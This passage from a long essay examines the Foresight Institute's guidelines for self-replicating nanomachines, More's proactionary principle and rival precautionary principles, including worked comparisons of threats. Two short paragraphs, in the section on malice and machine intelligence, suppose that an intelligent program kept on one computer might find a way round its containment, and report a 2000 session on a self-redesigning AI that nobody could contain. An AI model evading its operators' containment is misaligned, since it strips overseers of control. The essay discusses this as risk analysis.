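### Blueprints that cannot evolve

Kurzweil's other example of fine-grained relinquishment, a ban on replicators that carry their own plans, went further than the guidelines. Version 3.7 allowed such plans but called for designers to encrypt them so that any copying error would turn them into nonsense.

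Living things evolve partly because many copying errors do little harm. A gene with one wrong letter may still work, and occasionally it works better and the organism's descendants inherit the improvement. Encryption is meant to prevent such small changes. With a suitable cipher, a single wrong digit in the stored text garbles the whole plan when the machine decodes it. The copy then fails completely, so natural selection has no working variants to act on.

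This protects only the blueprint. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports a warning by Peter Silcox about machines that copy themselves by examining their own structure instead of reading a plan. Such machines would pass on any accidental change in their bodies. If a change disabled the part meant to prevent evolution, nothing would stop the machine's descendants from evolving.

The guidelines also recommended encrypting instructions to discourage piracy and irresponsible copying. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought encryption as a defence against hijacking was the most interesting idea in the document. Since viruses hijack the machinery of cells, he wondered whether cells had evolved their own encryption. He thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but people could relax them later, as they had relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA.

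### An imaginary oil-eating machine

Suppose a company wants to clean up an oil spill on a beach with machines the size of bacteria. In its first design, each machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, runs on oil and builds one copy of itself every hour from the carbon in the oil. The company needs to release only one, because after sixty doublings, or two and a half days, there would be about a tonne of them.

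This design breaks the central rule. Oil seeps naturally from the sea floor, and people keep it in tanks and engines, so the machines would still have food after the beach was clean. Each one also carries a complete, unencrypted plan. A copying error might produce a machine that can digest the oils in living plants. The machines have no termination date, and nobody could trace them back to the company.

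The company's engineers first redesign the machine to need a "vitamin", a synthetic catalyst that does not occur in nature and must make up a thousandth of the machine's weight. A kilogram of catalyst therefore limits the machines to a total of one tonne, however much oil there is. But someone has to spread the catalyst on the beach, where the machines would still be multiplying outdoors. Lawyers would have to decide whether a beach treated with catalyst is a "natural, uncontrolled environment".

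The engineers therefore move the copying indoors. Constructors in a sealed tank receive encrypted instructions from a computer in the next room, multiply until there are enough, and then build oil eaters. Only the oil eaters go to the beach, and they can digest oil but have no tools for building anything. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends the same separation for medical devices, which a factory would make and a doctor would inject. The engineers also route the control signals throughout each machine, limit each oil eater's life to thirty days, number every batch and record what the constructors make. The company accepts the guidelines and buys insurance. Its design now passes, though the company still has to check what else on the beach the oil eaters might damage.

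A constructor that leaks into the drains has neither instructions nor catalyst. If each of these two safeguards fails once in a thousand leaks, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million leaks. This figure applies only to accidents, because an employee who wants to release the machines can make both safeguards fail at once.

The safe design also costs more, because it gives up the self-replication that made the original idea so cheap. The company has to manufacture and transport a tonne of oil eaters instead of releasing a single machine and waiting for it to copy itself.

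Something similar happened with real microbes, according to an account that Freitas and Merkle quote. Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric patented an engineered oil-eating bacterium in 1981, but worries about mutant bacteria soon led the American authorities to ban the use of engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories. The ban delayed the use of bacteria to clean up oil spills by a few years, until scientists found better strains without genetic engineering. After field tests in 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the method cost about a fifth as much as earlier ones. So people gave up using engineered microbes outdoors without giving up bacterial cleanup. However, the replacement bacteria also multiplied outdoors. The ban was based on how people made the microbe, whereas the Foresight guidelines were based on what the replicator could do.

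### Joy's suggestion and More's concession

At the Foresight Institute's gathering for its supporters in Palo Alto from 19 to 21 May 2000, Joy took part in Jacobstein's session on the draft guidelines and outlined his suggestion that developers should have to carry insurance. An insurer will charge more for a risky design, which gives the developer a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. Compulsory insurance would also repair a weakness in strict liability, a legal idea Joy had mentioned in his essay, because a small company that causes a large accident can otherwise go bankrupt instead of paying for the damage.

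The discounts in version 3.7 are milder than Joy's suggestion, because a developer can ignore a discount but not a requirement. Even a requirement would not have dealt with the danger that worried him most, the loss of the biosphere, because neither a developer nor an insurer could pay for it. Insurers would also have struggled to set a price, because there had been no accidents with assemblers on which to base the odds.

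In an essay published by the Extropy Institute that month, Max More compared relinquishment to disarmament, but he allowed that there might be a place for voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment of "inherently dangerous means where safer technological paths are available". The concession is narrow, because developers would set their own limits and would give up a dangerous design only when they had a safer one. The oil-eating machine meets both conditions, but an engineered germ with no safe substitute would not.

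Some people in nanotechnology wanted to go further than More. Freitas and Merkle, who were working to make assemblers possible, argued that national and international law should prohibit artificial replicators that are not inherently safe. An inherently safe replicator, in their sense, could not evolve or survive mutation, and would not compete with living things for resources or use them as raw material. Version 3.7 of the guidelines also expressed the hope that they would eventually become specific enough for the law to enforce, perhaps through laboratory certificates, stiff penalties and unannounced inspections (Joy had also asked for inspections).

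The two sides were therefore closer than talk of Neville Chamberlain suggests. No one on either side defended building a replicator that could live on whatever it found outdoors, and several wanted more than promises to prevent it. They still disagreed about the rest of the field. The drafters wanted developers to have as much opportunity as safety allowed, whereas Joy doubted that anyone could pursue the knowledge safely.

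### Manufacturing without replicators

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, changed what the guidelines were about. It argued that systems that do not copy themselves make molecular manufacturing simpler and more efficient, so nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need. Drexler (2004) summarised this argument for general readers in *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

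In a factory of this kind, tiny machines fixed in place make small blocks, and slightly larger machines join the blocks into bigger ones. Merkle had called this convergent assembly. If each stage joins eight cubes into one twice as wide, thirty stages turn cubes a nanometre wide into one about a metre wide. Production can still grow quickly, because people can use tools to make more tools. But a machine taken out of the factory would be, in the words of the Foresight Institute, "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

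Drexler still thought he had been right to warn about the risks in 1986, but he regretted the catchy name "grey goo" and wished he had started earlier to describe a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He now thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology while competing with one another, rather than what the machines might do by accident.

If Drexler and Phoenix were right, free-living replicators are an ideal subject for partial relinquishment, because manufacturers would lose almost nothing by giving them up. Engineers could separate the benefits from the dangers in this case, although Kurzweil had argued that the benefits and dangers of technology are deeply entangled. But people who want a replicator because it is dangerous would still have a reason to do the difficult engineering.

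Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines that year. Version 3.7 had explained how to make replicators safe, whereas version 4 advised developers to manufacture without them and to use them only in "approved and controlled circumstances". It also defined a self-replicating machine as one that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build devices like itself. Under this definition, the constructors in the oil company's tank are not self-replicating, because their instructions come from outside. This classification is reasonable as long as they have no memory in which to store those instructions.

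Joy, Kurzweil and More all sent Jacobstein comments while he was preparing version 5 of the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* in 2005. In the next version, Jacobstein (2006) distinguished autonomous replicators from those that depend on outside control. He wrote that manufacturers needed neither kind, but that dependent replicators might be useful in medicine, in environmental monitoring and for some security purposes. He also noted that Freitas and Merkle had listed 137 properties of replicator designs, and he regarded each as a place where an engineer could add a safeguard.

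The need for defence complicated this division. Jacobstein thought that protection against hostile replicators might need an immune system of machines that could respond quickly, some of them dependent replicators. Kurzweil expected the defenders to need to copy themselves on the spot, and he wanted to exempt them from the rule against replicating in nature. That exemption would let people deliberately spread replicators through the environment, with only software to stop them from multiplying without limit. Joy had rejected a similar shield in 2000. If defence requires free-living replicators, then they have a use, and giving them up is no longer a negligible loss.

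### Rules without consequences

The NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke its rules on recombinant DNA, but the Foresight Institute had no such power to enforce its nanotechnology guidelines. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, which hoped to make assemblers. Its support meant less because Merkle and Freitas, who had helped to write the guidelines, both worked there. In the Foresight Institute's announcement of June 2000, James Von Ehr, who ran Zyvex, proposed that funders, including military ones, demand a pledge to follow the guidelines before they paid for advanced nanotechnology research.

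Version 4 turned the guidelines into three scorecards, for professionals, industry and governments. Users gave themselves zero to five points for each item, as in the quality programmes that many companies ran. In a lecture in July 2005, the lawyer Martine Rothblatt objected that the guidelines did not include instructions for what to do with the score. A total can also hide failure on the most important items. The professional scorecard has eight items, two of which are about avoiding self-replicating machines. A nanotechnologist who ignored both but followed the other six perfectly would score 30 out of 40.

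Rothblatt wanted a treaty to give one international organisation the exclusive right to produce self-replicating machines. Her proposal resembles the American plan of 1946 for an authority that would run the dangerous part of the nuclear industry. Rothblatt's organisation would have been easier to set up, because no government or company yet had a replicator to hand over. But an organisation with a monopoly on replicators would itself need oversight.

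The guidelines nearly influenced American law. In 2003 Christine Peterson and Kurzweil testified to a committee of the House of Representatives and later advised it on the wording of a nanotechnology bill. The House version would have required a review of whether safe nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and the distribution of development tools. The final law required only a single study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible as a way to manufacture things. Glenn Reynolds, one of the drafters, complained that self-assembling devices already existed, so on a narrow reading the study was like studying whether computer chips were possible.

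Jacobstein acknowledged in 2006 that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made it hard to get the guidelines accepted. Companies that sold sunscreen or carbon nanotubes had no plans to build machines that might destroy the biosphere, and they had little to gain from signing a document about such machines.

It is also impossible to tell whether the guidelines worked. Nobody has released a replicator that breaks them, but nobody knew how to build one. Lewis (2009) compared them with the safety rules for recombinant DNA that biologists agreed on in 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The biologists already had the technique and had paused some experiments while they worked out how to do them safely. Lewis argued that self-replicating nanotechnology was still decades away, and that none of the work needed in the next ten years or so depended on having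 rules about escaping machines.

Early rules have an advantage because, as Joy had argued about arms races, restraint is easier at the start, before anyone owns the technology or earns money from it. But the drafters had to guess which machines to forbid. In 2000 they spent much of their effort on making assemblers safe, and four years later Drexler explained that manufacturers would not need assemblers.

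### Malice, microbes and machine intelligence

The guidelines are much better at preventing accidents than attacks. A skilled enough engineer can put the plans back into a constructor or remove its termination date. Jacobstein conceded that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. Kurzweil wrote in 2004 that each level of protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication, and concluded that society should keep its defences a step or more ahead of misuse. Fine-grained relinquishment therefore doesn't settle whether defence can keep up with misuse, the question on which Joy and his critics disagreed most.

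Even so, safeguards can make an attack harder. A saboteur who steals a machine that depends on an artificial vitamin has to redesign its chemistry before it can spread, which may take years of expert work, while one who steals a free-living replicator only has to release it. The safeguards are most useful against people who can copy a design but not invent one, a group Joy was especially worried about.

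These safeguards are much less useful in genetics. Biologists can make a laboratory strain depend on a nutrient, and in 1976 Roy Curtiss and colleagues produced a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* this way. But an attacker can start from a wild germ, which already carries its own genetic instructions and gets its nutrients from its host. Kurzweil hoped that nanotechnology would one day replace the DNA in living cells with instructions sent from outside, so that the broadcast architecture would work in biology too, but this would protect only the altered cells.

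The rules have no obvious counterpart for machine intelligence. The broadcast architecture removes the instructions from the machine and leaves a harmless constructor. An intelligent program consists of instructions, so removing them would leave nothing useful. It also needs no rare ingredient to copy itself, only a computer with enough capacity. Its operators could keep it on a single machine and record what it does, but this is not equivalent to a missing vitamin, because a program intelligent enough to understand the arrangement might find a way around it.

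Participants at the May 2000 gathering were already discussing this difficulty. According to the programme, the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), Merkle's session on technical fixes would cover the broadcast architecture and similar methods, which could "effectively eliminate" accidental gray goo. Peter Voss led a session on an AI that could redesign itself and change its own goals. He found it hard to see how anyone could contain, control or outsmart such a system. He proposed no design rules, and suggested that the best people could do was try to predict what values it would develop.

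## What does the proactionary principle require?

Under the proactionary principle, which Max More proposed in 2004, people should be free to innovate unless someone can justify a restriction. Unlike the Foresight guidelines, which were written for the developers of one technology, the principle covers all technologies and is meant mainly for people who might want to restrict one. More wanted it to replace the precautionary principle, which he believed governments were using to stop valuable technologies before anyone had shown that they did harm.

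### Rio and Wingspread

Asbestos shows why people wanted a precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, which often came too late to prevent severe damage.

Many official documents contain a version of the precautionary principle, but they word it differently. Governments agreed on the best-known version at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It covers threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, and under it governments should not put off cost-effective protection merely because the science is not yet certain. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote another version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. (More dates it to 1999.) It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment,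 and calls for precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Max More called versions of the precautionary principle like Rio's weak and those like Wingspread's strong, because only the weak ones require the possible harm to be serious or irreversible. If an early study suggested that a new garden spray turns some lawns yellow for a week, the Rio version would not apply, but under the Wingspread version someone should already be taking precautions. Rio also only rules out an excuse for inaction, whereas Wingspread calls for action.

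More also described a version stricter than either Rio or Wingspread, under which nobody may develop a new technology without scientific proof that it will do no harm. He did not name anyone who supported it. It closely resembles a definition in *Better Never?*, which More cites, an article by Sam Kazman attacking the precautionary principle and published by The Atlas Society.

More's quotation from the Wingspread statement also omits the last two sentences, which call for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected, and for examining every alternative, including doing nothing. More put very similar requirements into his own principle a year later.

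### Six criticisms

More made six criticisms of the precautionary principle and said that all versions of it were skewed against progress. Some of the criticisms apply much better to the Wingspread Statement than to the Rio Declaration.

| More's criticism | Wingspread (strong) | Rio (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| It assumes the worst case | Applies, because any threat of harm is enough | Applies in part, because a small chance of serious harm may be enough |
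| It distracts people from established dangers | Applies | Applies in part, because states with little money must still choose |
| It assumes that restrictions do no harm | Applies, because the text does not mention costs | Applies less, because measures must be cost-effective |
| It ignores the benefits of technology and favours nature over people | Applies in part, because users must examine alternatives | Applies in part |
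| It wrongly shifts the burden of proof | Applies | Does not apply, because the text does not assign the burden |
| It conflicts with the common law, which makes people pay for harm in proportion to the foreseeable risk | Applies when a precaution stops an activity before it has harmed anyone | Applies only if governments choose a ban |

Kazman thought the distinction made very little difference in practice because the developer ends up with the burden of proof under either version. That may be true with some regulators, but it does not follow from the Rio text.

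Requiring measures to be "cost-effective" protects innovators less than it seems to, because the cheapest way to reach a goal is cost-effective even if the goal is not worth reaching. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 is closer to what More wanted. According to *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013), officials who invoke precaution under that guidance must also weigh costs and benefits, keep measures proportionate, and follow new scientific findings.

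More's complaint about favouring nature applies better to some campaigners than to the Rio Declaration, which puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, quotes this line as evidence that precaution began as a way to protect human life.

More also claimed that a widely applied precautionary principle would have prevented X-rays, electricity and chlorinated water. But dirty water was a serious threat to health, so an official could have cited precaution in favour of chlorine. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this kind of difficulty his main objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that the strong form of the principle leads "in no direction at all" because every step carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing.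 For example, long testing of a new drug protects patients from side effects but also keeps the drug from patients who need it. If Sunstein is right, the bias More complained of arises because people notice the risks of new things and overlook the risks of going without them.

### From seven points to ten

Natasha Vita-More chaired the Vital Progress Summit, the Extropy Institute's online gathering of 2004 from which the principle came. Besides Kurzweil and Peterson, the keynote participants included Robert Freitas and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing. Version 1.0, a draft for public comment, has seven points:

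1. The freedom to innovate is valuable, so people who propose restrictions bear the burden of proof.
2. Judge risks by the available science, not by popular perception, and allow for common biases in reasoning.
3. Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat technological risks like natural ones, and count the benefits of technology in full.
5. Count what people lose by abandoning a technology, and the risks of whatever they use instead.
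6. Consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. Discount harm that people can adapt to, and keep the restriction in proportion.
7. When choosing among restrictions, put intelligent life before other species, human health before the environment, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and lasting harm before temporary harm.

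An official who wanted to ban an insect-resistant maize would therefore have to show that it was likely to do serious harm. She would also have to compare the maize with the insecticides that farmers would otherwise spray, and consider whether a smaller step, such as keeping it away from wild relatives, would be enough. The principle does allow restrictions. Max More compared new technologies to flowers, which people should inspect and weed where necessary, but he generally preferred compensation and repair to prohibition.

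More revised the text several times. Version 1.2, of July 2005, announced nine component principles but listed ten. It added openness, simplicity and a date for revisiting each decision. In a draft he sent to a mailing list that November, More moved the preference for addressing proven threats into the list of priorities and replaced it with a new point about people's differing values. *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* kept those ten points but changed some details.

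| Point in March 2008 | Difference from version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Guard the freedom to innovate | None in substance |
| Use best objective methods | Adds disinterested experts, a devil's advocate, review panels and published forecasting methods |
| Be comprehensive | Adds all reasonable alternatives, including no action |
| Embrace input | New in 2005: consider everyone whom the decision may affect |
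| Simplify | New in 2005: use no more complexity than necessary |
| Prioritize and triage | Combines two points, drops the preference for intelligent life over other species, and adds a preference for measures that are likely to succeed |
| Apply measures proportionally | Adds that restrictions should be as narrow as they can be while still working |
| Respect diversity in values | New in 2005: let people make their own informed trade-offs where feasible |
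| Treat symmetrically | None |
| Revisit and refresh | New in 2005; the 2008 text adds that the review must come early enough for affordable correction |

Most of version 1.0 restates More's criticisms of precaution as instructions. The 2008 version reads more like a general procedure for making decisions, and a cautious regulator could accept most of it. More summed it up in the slogan "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." None of these revisions changed who bears the burden of proof.

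### Two threats

The rules in More's list of priorities can conflict. For example, a government might have enough money to deal with only one of two threats. Threat A is a common pollutant that is certain to kill 10,000 people every year. Threat B is a new kind of replicator with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. B causes 8 million expected deaths a year (8 billion divided by 1,000), 800 times as many as A.

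| Rule in the March 2008 version | Puts first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known and proven threats before hypothetical risks | A | People are already dying of it |
| Immediate threats before remote ones | A | There is an even chance that B will not strike for almost 700 years |
| More certain threats before less certain ones | A | A's harm is certain, while B's has a yearly chance of 0.1 percent |
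| Highest expected value | B | 8 million expected deaths against 10,000 |
| Irreversible harm before temporary harm | B | Nobody would be left to recover |

More did not explain which rule should take priority, and his wording about expected value makes the problem worse. An expected value is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so it already accounts for certainty. He advised people to choose the measure with the highest expected value "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats", which counts certainty again. If the government multiplies by the probability twice, B's score falls from 8 million to 8,000, below A's 10,000.

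The clause on irreversible harm favours B if the government considers humanity as a whole. But death is also irreversible for each of A's victims, and More had called ordinary deaths the "serial extinction of humanity" in his reply to Joy. The clause therefore favours B only if losing everyone at once is worse than losing the same number of people one by one.

Under the rule on proportion, people should consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". B is as severe as a threat can be, and its severity can't be discounted for adaptation because nobody can adapt to extinction. But More did not define a significant probability. B has a 0.1 percent chance of striking in one year and a 9.5 percent chance of striking within a century. A government that set the threshold at 1 percent could therefore restrict B if it looked a century ahead, but not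 if it looked one year ahead. The clauses on severity and irreversibility both support acting against B, but they do not settle whether to restrict it.

The list becomes consistent if each preference applies only when other things are equal. A reader proposed adding this condition in a comment on a post by Econlib (2007), and thought the list might otherwise be "dangerously misleading". The preference for immediate threats would then decide only between threats of similar size, and B would come first. More's 2008 version does not include the condition.

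Another solution is to read "known and proven" as describing the evidence for a threat rather than its probability. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so an asteroid strike is a proven threat even though it is very unlikely in any given year. This reading would give B the same status as A if B were an asteroid, but not if B were a machine nobody had built, like most of the machines Joy feared.

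The government does not need to know B's probability precisely. B would cause as many expected deaths as A if its yearly chance were 1 in 800,000, so it causes more unless the estimate of 1 in 1,000 is at least 800 times too high. By the same arithmetic, money spent on B saves more lives than money spent on A if it removes more than an eight-hundredth of B's danger. But the government may not know how to reduce the danger even that much. In 2008 More added a preference for proposals "more likely to be accomplished with the available resources", which would then be a good reason to deal with the pollutant first.

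### Who must prove what?

Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions works well when mistakes are small. If a new food additive makes people ill, doctors notice, regulators get their proof, and the company withdraws the product and pays the victims. Max More wanted people to learn by acting in this way. With threat B, however, the first proof might be the disaster itself, which would leave nobody to compensate. The people asking for a restriction may also be unable to get the evidence they need, because the developer usually owns the designs and test results.

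On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly took learning by acting further than More did. He thought small, precise experiments cannot reveal how a technology will behave once many people use it. His version of the principle is to try a new idea immediately and keep testing it for as long as it exists, without ever declaring it "proven safe". This approach depends on people surviving the trials. It is stricter about old technologies than most regulation is, and much looser about new ones.

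More (2006) distrusted regulators partly because he thought regulation would do least about the uses people feared most. Nobody would submit a nanotechnology weapon meant for terrorists to the Food and Drug Administration, he pointed out. He also worried that global rules would impose the most restrictive policies on everyone, and he preferred industry standards, self-regulation and published scorecards. He was right that terrorists would not seek approval, but they would not complete scorecards either, and an honest developer can also cause a disaster by accident.

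In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, the essayist Brian Tomasik opposes placing a heavy burden of proof on either side, because both approaches lead to extreme conclusions. He would compare expected values instead. Suppose banning a safe technology would deprive society of one unit of benefit, while allowing a disastrous one would do 1,000 units of harm. A ban then does less harm on average than allowing the technology if the chance of disaster exceeds about 1 in 1,000. How strong the evidence for a ban must be depends on the stakes, regardless of who made the proposal. Tomasik adds that expected values justify great caution about new technologies that could transform the world.

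Holbrook and Briggle would replace the burden of proof with a "burden of risk". For each proposal, they want people to discuss who should pay for research to reduce the uncertainty, who would suffer if something went wrong, and who would have to limit the damage. These questions are useful because More's burden of proof settles only who must produce the evidence, not who pays for it.

### Keeping a way back

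Jamais Cascio, a writer for the website WorldChanging, proposed a compromise in 2006. His reversibility principle, quoted in *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), calls for "a strong bias towards the ability to step back and reverse the decision" if harm becomes more likely. People would also have to consider unintended uses, interactions with existing technology and the benefits they would lose by not going ahead. They would revisit the decision whenever relevant information emerged.

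Cascio applied this to genetically modified organisms, which he thought engineers should design to be removable from the environment if problems appeared. This is a stricter requirement for developers than More's tenth point, under which a government sets a date to reconsider its decision. By that date, the organism may have spread too widely for a new decision to matter. The "vitamins" in the Foresight guidelines are a good example of what Cascio wanted, because people could stop a machine from copying itself by withholding the compound it needs.

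Cascio offered the principle as a rule of thumb, and doubted whether reversal is always possible and whether anyone can predict the outcomes well enough to plan for it. The blog post that quotes him adds that companies may not give up a harmful product that makes money, that a ban may create a black market, and that armies never abandon a weapon once they have it. The claim about armies is too strong, since the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969.

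His principle is also biased toward bans, which can look reversible even when their effects are not. A government can lift a ban on a medicine after ten years, but it cannot bring back the patients who died waiting. More would insist on counting those deaths. Reversibility is most useful when the worst outcome of going ahead is permanent for everyone and little is lost by keeping the option to reverse the decision.

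### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defended precaution only for cases where harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, a loss from which nothing recovers. For harm that stays local, they accepted ordinary risk management, which weighs costs and benefits. Where ruin is possible, they required whoever proposes the action to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

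Their argument has two mathematical parts. One concerns repetition. If each of many actions carries a separate risk *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* of them is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of ruin is about 1 percent after 100 actions, 63 percent after 10,000, and more than 99 percent after 50,000. Each action may look reasonable by itself. Taleb and colleagues concluded that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

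However, this result assumes that the risk does not fall. If a danger starts at 1 in 1,000 a year and halves every year, the chance that it ever strikes stays below 0.2 percent. In reply, More could argue that people would reduce the risk through better technology, for instance by learning to disable a replicator. He would then have to show that new technologies remove such risks faster than they add them.

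The other part concerns the size of the harm. Because ruin is permanent, Taleb and colleagues treated its harm as infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit, as in Pascal's wager. On this view, B comes before A whether the chance of ruin is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion. The standard objection to Pascal also applies, because caution can end in ruin too. Giving up a technology might leave people without a defence against a natural plague that would kill everyone. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, so we cannot rank them by expected harm even if one danger is a million times more likely than the other.

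Taleb and colleagues also rejected More's rule that people should treat natural and technological risks alike. They argued that natural variation mostly happens locally and in small steps, and that life on Earth has survived trillions of such variations over 3 billion years. An engineered product can spread across a connected world within a few years, so one mistake can have effects everywhere. More had relied on the biochemist Bruce Ames, who showed that most of the dangerous chemicals people take in are natural. As More said, a molecule has the same effect whatever its origin, but this fact cannot be used to predict how far a new organism will spread.

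On these grounds Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on genetically modified organisms, but not on nuclear energy, whose possible harm they considered more limited and better understood. They refused to accept the absence of disaster so far as evidence of safety. This makes sense for a disaster that can happen only once, but it means that no number of safe harvests would satisfy them, and a developer would instead have to show that any harm would stay local.

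### Precaution for catastrophes

Cass Sunstein, who had rejected the strong precautionary principle, later defended a precautionary principle for catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay when the costs of protection come now and the benefits come much later. Sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the worst outcome.

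Sunstein's version suits the case of the two threats better than treating catastrophe as infinitely bad does, because it starts from expected value and can still distinguish a likely catastrophe from an unlikely one. It also casts doubt on More's rule of dealing with immediate threats first, since Sunstein regarded the habit of putting off distant ones as a mistake to correct.

When nobody knows the probabilities, some defenders of precaution use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Someone who wanted to minimise their largest possible regret would choose the second, because the most they could regret is that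 loss of 1. This rule is closer to More's thinking, since it counts missed opportunities as losses.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore accepts maximin only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, the threat is realistic, and people care relatively little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum. More and Joy would disagree about the last two conditions. Joy thought runaway replicators were realistic and that people could live well without more technology. More hoped for an end to ageing, so he cared a great deal about gains above the minimum.

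### How different are the two principles?

Holbrook and Briggle argued that the precautionary and proactionary principles lie on one continuum. Both apply when a new technology might do good or harm and scientists are uncertain how much. The two sides disagree over how much people should know before they act, though neither wants to release completely unknown chemicals or shut down all industry. A precautionary official would inspect a technology before allowing its use, while a proactionary one would allow it and then inspect the results, which More compared to inspecting flowers rather than seeds.

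Holbrook and Briggle also pointed out that people choose whichever principle suits them. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, was precautionary about fracking (breaking up rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas) but proactionary about solar and wind power. A libertarian may become precautionary about drilling next door. They concluded that a principle can guide a discussion but doesn't determine the decision, and the conflict between the rules in More's list supports this conclusion.

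Veronika Lipinska and Steve Fuller, who were writing a book about the proactionary principle, objected to this in an e-mail debate published in *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues, 2013). Lipinska held that each principle contains a moral judgement about which risks are acceptable, so treating them as matters of degree deprives them of their content. Fuller thought they expressed opposite views of what human beings are for. In his account, a precautionary person sees humans as part of nature, while a proactionary one sees them as giving nature its meaning and thinks they should go beyond their biological origins. He agreed that practical decisions involve compromises, but said it matters which presumption people start from. For example, a judge can assume that fracking is harmful until the drillers show that the damage would be minimal,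 or harmless until opponents show that damage is probable.

Holbrook and Briggle seem to be right about most products. Tests on a new pesticide, for example, will usually give both sides enough evidence to reach similar decisions. Fuller's presumption matters when the evidence won't arrive until it is too late, as with assemblers in 2000, because then whoever bears the burden of proof loses.

In their 2013 paper, Holbrook and Briggle also observed that no official policy cited the proactionary principle and that few academics outside transhumanism had discussed it. Discussion of the principle is still rare. No paper from 2025 or 2026 on the main preprint server for computer science appears to use it by name, though the server doesn't cover books or most law and philosophy journals. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies the precautionary principle to AI, whereas More has used his proactionary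 principle to argue against calls to halt AI.

### A proactionary welfare state

Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, has been the main academic supporter of the proactionary principle, but he and Lipinska changed its politics. More's aim was to protect innovators from the state. In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, the sociologist Matthew David and the technology adviser Dora Meredith say that the 2014 book rejects the idea that free markets are enough and replaces the welfare state's promise of protection with an equal "right to enhance" oneself.

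In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, written for a handbook of centre-left ideas, Fuller (2014) complained that only entrepreneurs are free to take risks openly, and then only to make money. He wanted the state to spread that attitude to everyone. The state would encourage risks comparable to those earlier generations took, monitor and publicise the consequences, and compensate people who were harmed. He proposed to measure progress by how freely and knowledgeably people accept greater risk.

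Fuller and Lipinska also propose "hedgenomics", in which people who share a genetic condition pool their resources. They would extend intellectual property to the human genome and have groups hold it in common, so that companies could not take possession of it. David and Meredith asked why anyone should call it property if it passes directly into the public domain. They welcomed the attempt to bring fairness into transhumanism, but noted that the plan relies on ordinary people to steer research despite having very unequal information about it.

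Fuller also disagreed with More about the value of life. More regarded death as the great evil that technology should end, and version 1.0 put risks to human life among its highest priorities. Fuller asked people to treat everything they value as negotiable, "including their own lives", and to care more about the legacy of their decisions. The state would honour people who took risks, but would not protect them from the worst consequences of their own actions. Poor people may accept a dangerous trial because they need the money, which makes this arrangement hard to justify to them.

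Fuller compared humanity to a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably". Read strictly, this rules out any bet that could end in extinction, so it supports Joy's position more than Fuller probably intended. In an article for the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation, Fuller described one way to take limited risks. Vetted volunteers would take part in experiments on ships just outside the waters of countries with precautionary laws, provided that all the results were made public. That might be acceptable for a risky drug, which endangers only the person who takes it, but an engineered germ could also endanger people on shore who had not agreed to the risk.

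## Is relinquishment neo-Luddism?

After Joy's essay appeared, many readers dismissed him as a Luddite. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, recalled a "huge outcry" that linked Joy to Theodore Kaczynski and to Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who imagined a country whose people had destroyed their machines for fear of being supplanted. Kurzweil also called Joy's proposal apparently neo-Luddite. "Luddite" can refer to the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, the American activists who revived the name in 1990, or anyone who dislikes technology, so whether it fits Joy depends on which meaning is intended.

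### The machine-breakers

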